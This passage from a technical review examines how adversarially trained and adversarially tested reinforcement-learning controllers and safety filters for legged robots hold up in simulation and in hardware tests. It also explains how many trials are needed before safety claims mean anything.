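Recent constrained methods still train against a single adversary. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds robust versions of three safe-learning methods by adding an adversary that sees the agent's action and attacks the combined objective of reward and cost. This adversary can miss a violation when λ is low. *TCRL* trains against observation attacks linked from one step to the next. Its largest reported improvements under such attacks, across four tasks, are costs 190 times lower and rewards 1.34 times higher.

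### Attacking a finished walking controller

A designer can also search for failures after training, with the agent's policy frozen. This is easier than adversarial training because the adversary does not have to adapt to a changing policy.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* first attacked a simple controller that makes a four-legged robot walk without cameras. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes up to the same limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

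People found the weakness hard to exploit too. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to a similar reaction speed needed 1.4 seconds.

Training with random pushes of up to the same 100 newtons let the controller withstand stronger attacks, but a new learned adversary could still make it fall. *Keep on Going* (2025) similarly found that learned attacks on humanoid robots exposed weaknesses that random perturbations within the same limits didn't. It also found that random perturbations no longer affected policies trained against learned attacks.

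Retraining fixed the weakness that an attack had found, but not necessarily others. In one experiment, researchers retrained the controller against an adversary that could push the robot to only one side. They then trained a new adversary that could push both ways, and it toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes to the other side. In another experiment, the controller had trained only with pushes roughly from the front and back. One round of attack and retraining made it resist pushes to one side, but it needed a second round to resist pushes to the other.

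The harder target was a controller that a winning team had used in an underground robotics competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could distort the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, change its speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. No single kind of attack within these limits made the robot fall, but any two together did, so an adversary limited to one kind would have missed these failures.

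The attack on orientation and commands also worked on the real robot, though the researchers stopped the robot before it hit the ground. The attack failed in simulation and on the real robot when errors were limited to 2 degrees. The 3-degree limit is realistic, because the robot's own orientation estimate was off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

The researchers then retrained the controller, giving each simulated robot a 5 percent chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries failed to topple the retrained controller even with errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. Retraining barely changed its average joint torques or its accuracy in following speed commands.

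This is good evidence of robustness to the attacks that the new adversaries tried. But each run of the search settles on one kind of attack, and a failed search may have stopped at a local optimum. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness. By changing the adversary's bonuses, they found attacks that made the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor under the original controller. Constrained problems typically treat such events as costs, but these controllers had no cost budget.

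Retraining a constrained agent with only a few attacked episodes would also require measuring the cost of those episodes separately. If the robot with the box has a cost of 11 in the 5 percent of episodes with an attack and 5 in the rest, its average cost is 5.3, which is below the budget of 8 even though the attacked episodes exceed it.

### Targeted attacks on constrained teams

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) attacks the policies of agents that share a reward but each have their own cost budget. The attacker slightly alters some agents' observations but does not change the dynamics.

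The attack uses the team's own critic. It first looks for harmful actions the deceived agents could take, assuming the other agents adjust their own actions within a small range to limit the damage. It then searches for small changes in the observations that lead the deceived agents to choose those harmful actions.

One task is a robot-hand simulation with six agents. The table shows the total cost and the team's reward in episodes where the attacker deceives three of the agents with the version of the attack that uses the cost critic.

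| Training method | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, targeted attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |

The MAPPO-Lag team, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, looked perfectly safe under random noise, but the targeted attack raised its constraint cost without lowering its reward. For the two teams with the highest constraint costs, random noise did as much damage as the targeted attack, although the noise lowered their reward by 5 to 8 percent. The random-noise test was therefore most misleading for MAPPO-Lag.

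Costs varied widely between episodes, with a mean of 21.4 and a standard deviation of 9.6. Larger observation errors did not always do more harm, so testing only the largest size can miss the worst case. None of the four methods trained against an adversary, so the study shows where constrained training alone is vulnerable, but not which disturbances adversarial training would miss. Zhu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the observed cost differs from the predicted cost, but they did not test this.

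### A sound test for unseen disturbances

A test of a constrained agent should include new adversaries, trained against the frozen policy. *UACER* (2025) trains one for each finished agent, as Pinto and colleagues did, and also varies mass and friction. But a single new adversary may get stuck on a weak attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often work badly against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tuned the attacker for it. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. These attackers distort observations to lower the return. For a constrained agent, some of the attackers should maximize cost.

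The attackers should also differ from one another. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which robots that follow written instructions fail. Searching only for the most failures found hundreds, but they clustered around a few arrangements. Rewarding variety as well produced more varied failures, and the results suggest that retraining on less varied failures prepares a robot for a narrower range of scenes.

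The test should also include disturbances of kinds and sizes that the training adversary couldn't produce, such as delays, slippery floors and lasting faults. Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings using one set of altered robots and reported results on another. This is a useful precaution because a designer who uses the same set for both may unknowingly pick settings that suit the test. A high return against the training adversary is a poor guide for choosing settings, because the adversary may be weak.

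The test should report the share of episodes that contain a violation, with a confidence interval, as well as the average cost. If 6 of 200 episodes contain a violation, the rate is 3 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, so the test doesn't show that the true rate is below 5 percent. With no violations in n independent episodes, the true rate could still be about 3/n.

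A confidence interval on the failure rate covers only the disturbances in the test. With no falls in 1,000 random trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the fall rate under random pushes is about 0.3 percent, but the same controller fell every time under the learned attack. Testing one policy also doesn't show whether another training run would produce a safe one. If five out of five training runs produce safe policies, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is still about 45 percent. Lowering that bound to 10 percent takes 29 safe runs out of 29.

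The table compares some of the experiments with these requirements.

| Experiment | Cost constraint | New adversary for the finished policy | Disturbances not met in training | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | no | yes | yes | return only |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | no | adversaries from other runs | yes | return only |
| *UACER* | no | yes | yes | return only |
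| *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* | no | yes | yes | falls |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | yes | no | yes | average excess cost |
| Li and colleagues, dually robust agent | yes | no | no | violations during episodes |
| Queeney and Benosman | yes | no | yes | share of policies within budget, average cost |
| Zhu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | average cost |

No experiment with a cost constraint meets all the requirements. Lee and Lee tested their ratio method on forces beyond its training range, but without a cost budget. Queeney and Benosman come close, and they could still test their trained policies against new cost-maximizing adversaries. Zhu and colleagues could count the episodes that went over budget in their existing runs, but they would also need to include agents trained against an adversary.

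## Do adversarially trained policies stay safe on real robots?

In a simulator, the designer controls every disturbance. On a real robot, disturbances come from the floor, the motors and the people nearby, and nobody can guarantee that they stay within the adversary's bounds. Several groups have tested their robots under such conditions, but they trained different things:

- Wang and colleagues trained a safety filter with their algorithm MAGICS for the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the company Unitree. The learned adversary tugged at the robot.
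- Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, trained a filter that helps the Go2 jump across a gap. The learned adversary pushed its body.
- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a filter for the Go2 against a hostile opponent, and then trained a game-playing policy with the filter switched on.
- Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, trained a filter for the Go1, an older Unitree robot. They calculated the worst disturbance on a simple model instead of learning an adversary.
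- Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, trained walking and recovery policies for the Go2 with random pushes.
- Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a walking policy for the humanoid robot TOCABI with random disturbances of its joint torques.

All of these experiments concern avoiding falls or collisions. None tests an agent that learned to respect a cost budget, J_c ≤ b, while a learned adversary changed its dynamics. Two of Wu and colleagues' comparison agents come closest. They had a budget for safety violations and trained against a learning opponent, but that opponent was trained to win a game, not to make them exceed the budget.

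### How a safety filter works

A safety filter uses one policy, which can be any policy, for the task and another for safety. Adversarial training produces the safety policy, which serves as the fallback, and a safety critic Q_h(s, a, d).

The simplest filter switches from the task policy to the fallback policy when the safety value reaches zero. For the braking car, that value is g − v²/6 under the worst push, where g is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. If the task policy drives at a constant 2 m/s, the filter switches 0.67 m from the wall, and the fallback policy brakes fully. The car then stops right at the wall under the worst push, or 0.17 m short of it without a push.

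This switch changes the robot's behaviour abruptly. Oh and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, use a smoother rule, called a control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety value may fall. In each step, the filter solves

minimize the distance between a and the task policy's action, subject to: min over d of Q_h(s, a, d) ≥ β(V_h(s)),

where β(V) is at most V. With β(V) = 0.9V, the value may shrink by at most a tenth per step. At 2 m/s and with steps of 0.1 seconds, the car loses 0.2 m of safety value per step if nothing pushes it. The filter therefore starts to slow it down when the value drops below 2 m, which is 2.67 m from the wall. The first corrections are tiny and grow as the wall gets closer.

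This problem looks like the one a robust action governor solves, but it needs no model of the dynamics because the critic already includes the effect of the action. The program evaluates the critic on candidate actions. In the game-playing robot, it takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a safe action close to the proposed one, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

The minimum over d is harder to find. As in DRAC, the training adversary attacks the fallback policy, so it may miss the worst disturbance for the task policy's proposed action. Oh and colleagues therefore freeze the critic and continue training a copy of the adversary against many different control policies. The copy takes the proposed action as an input, so it can choose a different disturbance for each action.

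Because a learned critic has errors, only experiments can show how well the filter works.

### Tugging a robot harder than in training

The Go2 test by Wang and colleagues is the clearest case of an adversarially trained robot facing a disturbance beyond its training range. The robot's state has 36 numbers, and its policy sets targets for 12 joint motors. In this test, the robot has no cameras and relies on sensors for body motion, joint positions and foot contact. In simulation, the adversary could pull on the body with up to 50 newtons of force.

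For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a filter with ISAACS, an earlier method for the same safety game that updates each network by its own gradient. Both filters had the same network architecture and force limit, and both trained for 1.5 million steps. A person then tugged the real robot from different angles and with varying force.

With the MAGICS filter, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test, even though the pulling force peaked above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS filter, it failed under a pull that peaked below 120 newtons. A Go2 weighs about 150 newtons (a mass of about 15 kg), so the strongest tug was roughly four-fifths of the robot's weight.

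The force was thus more than twice the training limit, though the robot had trained on the same kind of force. Peak force is also only a rough measure of difficulty. A short jerk of 120 newtons may be easier to absorb than a steady pull of 60, because the robot can take a step and recover once the jerk ends.

Wang and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran. The two filters also didn't face the same pulls, because a person can't repeat a sequence of tugs exactly. The result shows that the robot can survive some pulls well beyond its training limit, but not how often it does. It is also weak evidence that MAGICS is better than ISAACS on hardware, although the simulated results for the underlying algorithm also favor MAGICS.

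### Jumping a gap and staying on the other side

A filter that only prevents failures can stop a robot from doing its task. Oh and colleagues gave the Go2 a task policy that walks towards the far side of a 25 cm gap. An ordinary filter keeps the robot from falling, but also from completing the jump. A filter that also aims for the far side makes the robot jump, but the robot may then fall on landing, because the goal counts as reached as soon as the robot reaches that side.

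Their filter uses two safety values. Let ℓ(s) be a target margin that is zero or positive when the robot is upright, close to the ground and beyond the gap. The stay value is

V_S(s) = max over π, min over ν, of the smallest value that h or ℓ takes from s onward.

If the stay value is zero or positive, the robot can remain safely on the far side under any allowed disturbance. The second value, the reach value, indicates whether the robot can get to such a state without falling or first arriving on the far side in a state where it can't stay safely. The program trains the stay value against an adversary, freezes it, and then trains the reach value. On the robot, the filter uses the reach value until the stay value becomes non-negative, and the stay value from then on.

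Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this filter keeps a safe crossing possible from almost every state where one exists. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot ever crosses, since the task policy could delay the crossing forever.

Each of three filters ran for 1,000 episodes in simulation while a learned adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons, in any direction and at any point.

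| Filter (simulation only) | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only avoids failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Also aims for the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also requires the robot to stay there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The third filter is clearly the best, but the robot still failed in about one episode in eight. These failures come from learning errors or from starts where no safe crossing existed, because with exact values the robot would not have failed from a start that allowed a safe crossing.

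Oh and colleagues show one successful jump with their filter on the real Go2. They don't report how many attempts they made or mention any pushes during the jump, and they show the other two filters only in simulation. The hardware result shows that the learned jump can work outside the simulator, but all the evidence for robustness comes from simulation.

### Playing against a person

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the main disturbance to a Go2 robot is its opponent in a touchdown game. The attacker has to reach a target line before time runs out, and the robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

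Wu and colleagues first trained the filter with MAGICS, against an opponent that tries to make the robot break one of these rules. They then trained the task policies for attack and defence against each other, with the filter correcting every action. In about a third of the simulated games, a player faced an older version of its opponent, to keep it from adapting to a single style of play. The task policies receive no information about the filter, but because they train with its corrections, they learn to play in ways that rarely trigger it. The same filter runs on the real robot, 50 times per second.

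Four other agents learned the task and safety together. One agent's training episodes ended at any violation, and another agent received a fixed penalty for each violation. The other two had a cost budget. One enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier, and the other with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within budget. All five trained with the same domain randomization.

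On hardware, each agent played ten rounds in each role against a person.

| Agent | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: rounds without a violation | Defending: held until time ran out | Defending: rounds without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and on the robot | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episodes end at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost budget, CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
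| Cost budget, Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The agents with a cost budget did badly. The CPO agent broke a rule in every round as attacker. It broke no rules as defender, but it moved passively across the field and never stopped the person, which shows why a safety rate is not very informative unless the robot also does its job.

A budget limits the expected cost against the opponents that the agent met in training. Wu and colleagues point out that a different opponent changes the distribution of situations, so the same policy may exceed its budget. The human opponent was new to the agents, but they were also unsafe in simulation. In simulated games of the same kind, the multiplier agent had a violation in about 32 percent of games and the CPO agent in 53 percent. The hardware results therefore don't show how much of the harm came from switching to a real robot and a human opponent.

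The agent with the filter had violations in 12 percent of the simulated games and in 3 of 20 rounds on hardware, so its safety carried over, as far as 20 rounds can show. It also faced a more demanding opponent. When it attacked, the person's average peak speed was 2.1 m/s, compared with 0.7 m/s against the multiplier agent. The person probably had to try harder because the robot played better, so the agents weren't tested under equal conditions.

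The hardware test doesn't separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of training with it, because none of the other agents had a filter there. In simulation, Wu and colleagues added the filter to the agents after training. In a symmetric version of the game, where both players attack, it raised the multiplier agent's share of games without a violation from 69 to 92 percent and its share of wins from 37 to 45 percent. In the attack-and-defence version, the one they also played on hardware, the share of games without a violation rose less, from 68 to 76 percent, and the share of wins fell from 63 to 50 percent.

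A policy trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. Still, for a designer who already has an agent with a cost budget, adding an adversarially trained filter seems to be the easiest way to reduce violations, at least in this game.

### An oil-soaked floor

The filter of Lin and colleagues protects a robot from collisions, whichever program steers it. A learned adversary would have to work on the full dynamics of a walking robot, which depend on the walking policy. Lin and colleagues instead describe the robot by three numbers, its position (x, y) and its heading θ:

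x′ = v cos θ + d_x
y′ = v sin θ + d_y
θ′ = w + d_θ

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, v is the commanded speed and w is the commanded turning rate. The disturbance d covers everything the model leaves out, such as slipping feet or a walking policy that follows commands badly. Because the model has only three variables, a program can compute the safety value under the worst disturbance on a grid, without adversarial training. The program did this for 1,000 random obstacle layouts, each with a random disturbance bound. A neural network then learned to predict the safety value from the bound and the robot's laser scan of its surroundings.

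On the robot, the filter estimates the bound on the disturbance from recent experience. If the model predicts that the robot will move 2 m in the next 2 seconds and it slides 2.6 m, the average disturbance was 0.3 m/s. The filter collects such estimates over a 2-second window, drops the outliers and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. The robot is therefore more cautious on a slippery floor than on a dry one, which reduces the problem of choosing the adversary's strength in advance.

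The filter also allows for errors in the network. In tests on new layouts, the network overestimated the safety value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1 percent of cases, so the filter intervenes as soon as the predicted value falls to 0.49 m.

In the hardware test, the Go1 had to cross a course with walls and round obstacles. In the second version, an oil-soaked tarp lay directly in front of the first obstacle. Lin and colleagues ran five control programs with and without the filter, ten times each. Two of the five steered straight for the goal and ignored obstacles.

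| Condition on the real robot | Collisions without a filter | Collisions with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal floor, five programs | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Oil-soaked tarp, five programs | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

On the normal floor, even the programs that ignored obstacles had no collisions in 20 runs with the filter, though the robot ran out of time in two. Without the filter, they collided in all 20 runs. The oil raised the collision rate with the filter from 2 to 18 percent.

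Lin and colleagues also tested one of the five programs with ABS, an earlier filter that is specific to that program and does not estimate the disturbance. With ABS, the robot collided in one run in ten on the normal floor and eight in ten on the oil, compared with none on the normal floor and one in ten on the oil with the new filter.

Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to the delay before the estimate reflects a change in the floor. The robot has already slid for a moment by the time the bound rises. The network may also make larger errors on the real robot than on the simulated layouts. A learned adversary would not remove either problem.

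In simulation, the filter reduced collisions only when it included the disturbance estimate. With the program that came with ABS, the robot collided in 25 of 100 runs without any filter, in 9 with the full filter, and in 35 with a filter that lacked the estimate. With that last filter, it also ran out of time in another 25 runs. The full filter was active 59 percent of the time and lowered the average speed from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s. In narrow real corridors, Lin and colleagues had to drop the 0.49 m allowance and ignore most of the laser scan to get good performance.

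The three-variable model also leaves out posture, so this filter can stop the robot from hitting a wall but not from falling over.

### Robots trained with random disturbances

These results don't show that a robot needs an adversary in training. SAC-Loco trains with random pushes of up to 700 newtons along each horizontal axis, lasting half a second to three seconds. Its structure resembles a safety filter. One policy walks and gives way to forces, a second restores balance, and a critic estimates whether the second could still save the robot. When this estimate falls below 0.9, the second policy takes over.

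Whenever the walking policy fell in simulation, the program stored the 150 time steps before the fall, and the recovery policy later practised from those states. This partly replaces an adversary, because it concentrates training on situations known to be dangerous.

A hand-designed rule replaces another part. It calculates how far the robot should shift its feet to cancel a push,

shift = v √(z/g) + F z / (m g),

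where z is the height of the body, v its speed, F the force, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity. For a 15 kg robot with its body at 0.3 m, moving at 0.5 m/s under a force of 100 newtons, the shift is about 0.29 m. Without this rule, the share of pushes between 300 and 600 newtons that the simulated robot survived fell from 91 to 31 percent.

On a real Go2, a person pulled a rope with a force gauge and tried to make the robot fall. Zhang and colleagues collected five failures for each of two earlier controllers, which they had retrained with the same random pushes. The average peak force in these failures was 120 newtons for one controller and 194 newtons for the other. SAC-Loco had no failures, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pulls it faced or how strong they were. They also don't report how many pulls the two earlier controllers survived, so the failure rates of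 those controllers can't be calculated.

This experiment and the MAGICS test both had a person pull a Go2. Together, the results suggest that training with strong random forces can produce a robot that withstands pulls as strong as those in the MAGICS test. But they aren't directly comparable, because the training force limits differ by a factor of 14, and the people, ropes and pulling patterns also differed. None of these groups ran a fair comparison, which would train one policy with random tugs and another with a learned adversary, both limited to 50 newtons, and apply the same measured forces to both on the real robot.

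Cha and colleagues use disturbances that depend on the robot's state but are not chosen to make the policy fail. They note that an error in a physical parameter acts like an extra torque at the joints, just as extra mass in the 1 kg block acted like a force against the push. Domain randomization can only produce the extra torques that the simulator's formulas allow. A small neural network with random weights can produce many others, such as friction in a gearbox that changes with the joint's position. The network gets new random weights at the start of each training episode and turns the current state into an extra torque for each joint, up to a fixed limit.

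These networks are untrained, so they don't search for the worst disturbance. But they use almost no compute and can't overpower the agent early in training, as a learned adversary can. Cha and colleagues report that policies trained this way were more robust than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on the real robot, TOCABI, which is 1.8 m tall and weighs 100 kg.

### The hardware tests side by side

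The table leaves out all simulated results. A failure is a fall, a collision or, in the game, any broken safety rule.

| Robot and method | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in the test | New to the robot? | Trials | Failures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, MAGICS filter | learned tugs up to 50 N | person's tugs, peak above 120 N | size yes, kind no | number not stated; 25 seconds | 0 | ISAACS filter failed at a lower peak |
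| Go2, gap-jumping filter | learned pushes up to 30 N | none applied | no | one jump shown | 0 | none on hardware |
| Go2, game-playing filter, attacking | learned opponents | human opponent | yes | 10 | 2 | 4 to 10 failures in 10 |
| Same, defending | learned opponents | human opponent | yes | 10 | 1 | 0 to 5 failures in 10 |
| Go1, obstacle filter, normal floor | worst case computed on a simple model | real floor and obstacles | layout yes | 50 | 1 | 31 in 50 without a filter |
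| Same, oil-soaked tarp | same | sudden loss of grip | cause yes, size perhaps not | 50 | 9 | 48 in 50 without a filter |
| Go2, SAC-Loco | random pushes up to 700 N per axis | person pulling a rope | probably not in size | not stated | 0 | five failures for each of two controllers |

Some test conditions were newer to the robot than others. The Go1's filter was never trained on oil, but its training included disturbance bounds of up to 1 m/s, and the slide on the oil may well have stayed within that. The MAGICS test is the only one in which the measured disturbance clearly exceeded the adversary's limit.

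### What a handful of trials can show

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of all trials. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95 percent confidence bound mentioned earlier. This approximation is a little high when n is small, so the table gives the exact values.

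| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The Go2's single successful jump is thus compatible with a robot that fails most of the time. The same is true of the 25-second tugging test if it counts as one trial. Counting each tug would give a larger n, but the tugs are not independent because they came from one person on one robot in one session. In the obstacle course, the filter had no collisions with four of the five programs in ten runs each on the normal floor. A collision rate of 26 percent remains plausible for each of these programs alone.

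The game-playing robot broke a rule in 2 of 10 rounds as attacker, so its true rate of rule-breaking could be from about 3 to 56 percent.

Small tests are better at comparing methods, if the difference is large. On the oil-soaked tarp, the robot collided in 8 of 10 runs with the ABS filter and in 1 of 10 with the new one. Two equally good filters would produce a gap at least this large in less than 1 percent of such experiments. As attacker, the game-playing robot was safe in 8 rounds and the multiplier agent in 2, a gap that equal agents would produce about 2 percent of the time. The agent whose training episodes ended at a violation was safe in 6 rounds. Its gap with the game-playing robot could easily be chance, because equal agents would differ by at least this much in more than half of such experiments. To tell a robot that is safe in 80 percent of rounds from one that is safe in 60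 percent, an experimenter needs about 80 rounds with each.

Even a long series of tests without a safety violation is evidence of safety only under the kinds of disturbance tested, and a person pulling a rope is not a worst-case adversary.

Testing a cost budget would take even more trials. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 30 percent of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, above a budget of 25. In ten trials, there is a 38 percent chance of at most two bad episodes, which would bring the measured average to 20 or less and make the policy appear to be within budget. A limit that applies at every step is easier to test, because a single violation shows that the policy has broken it.
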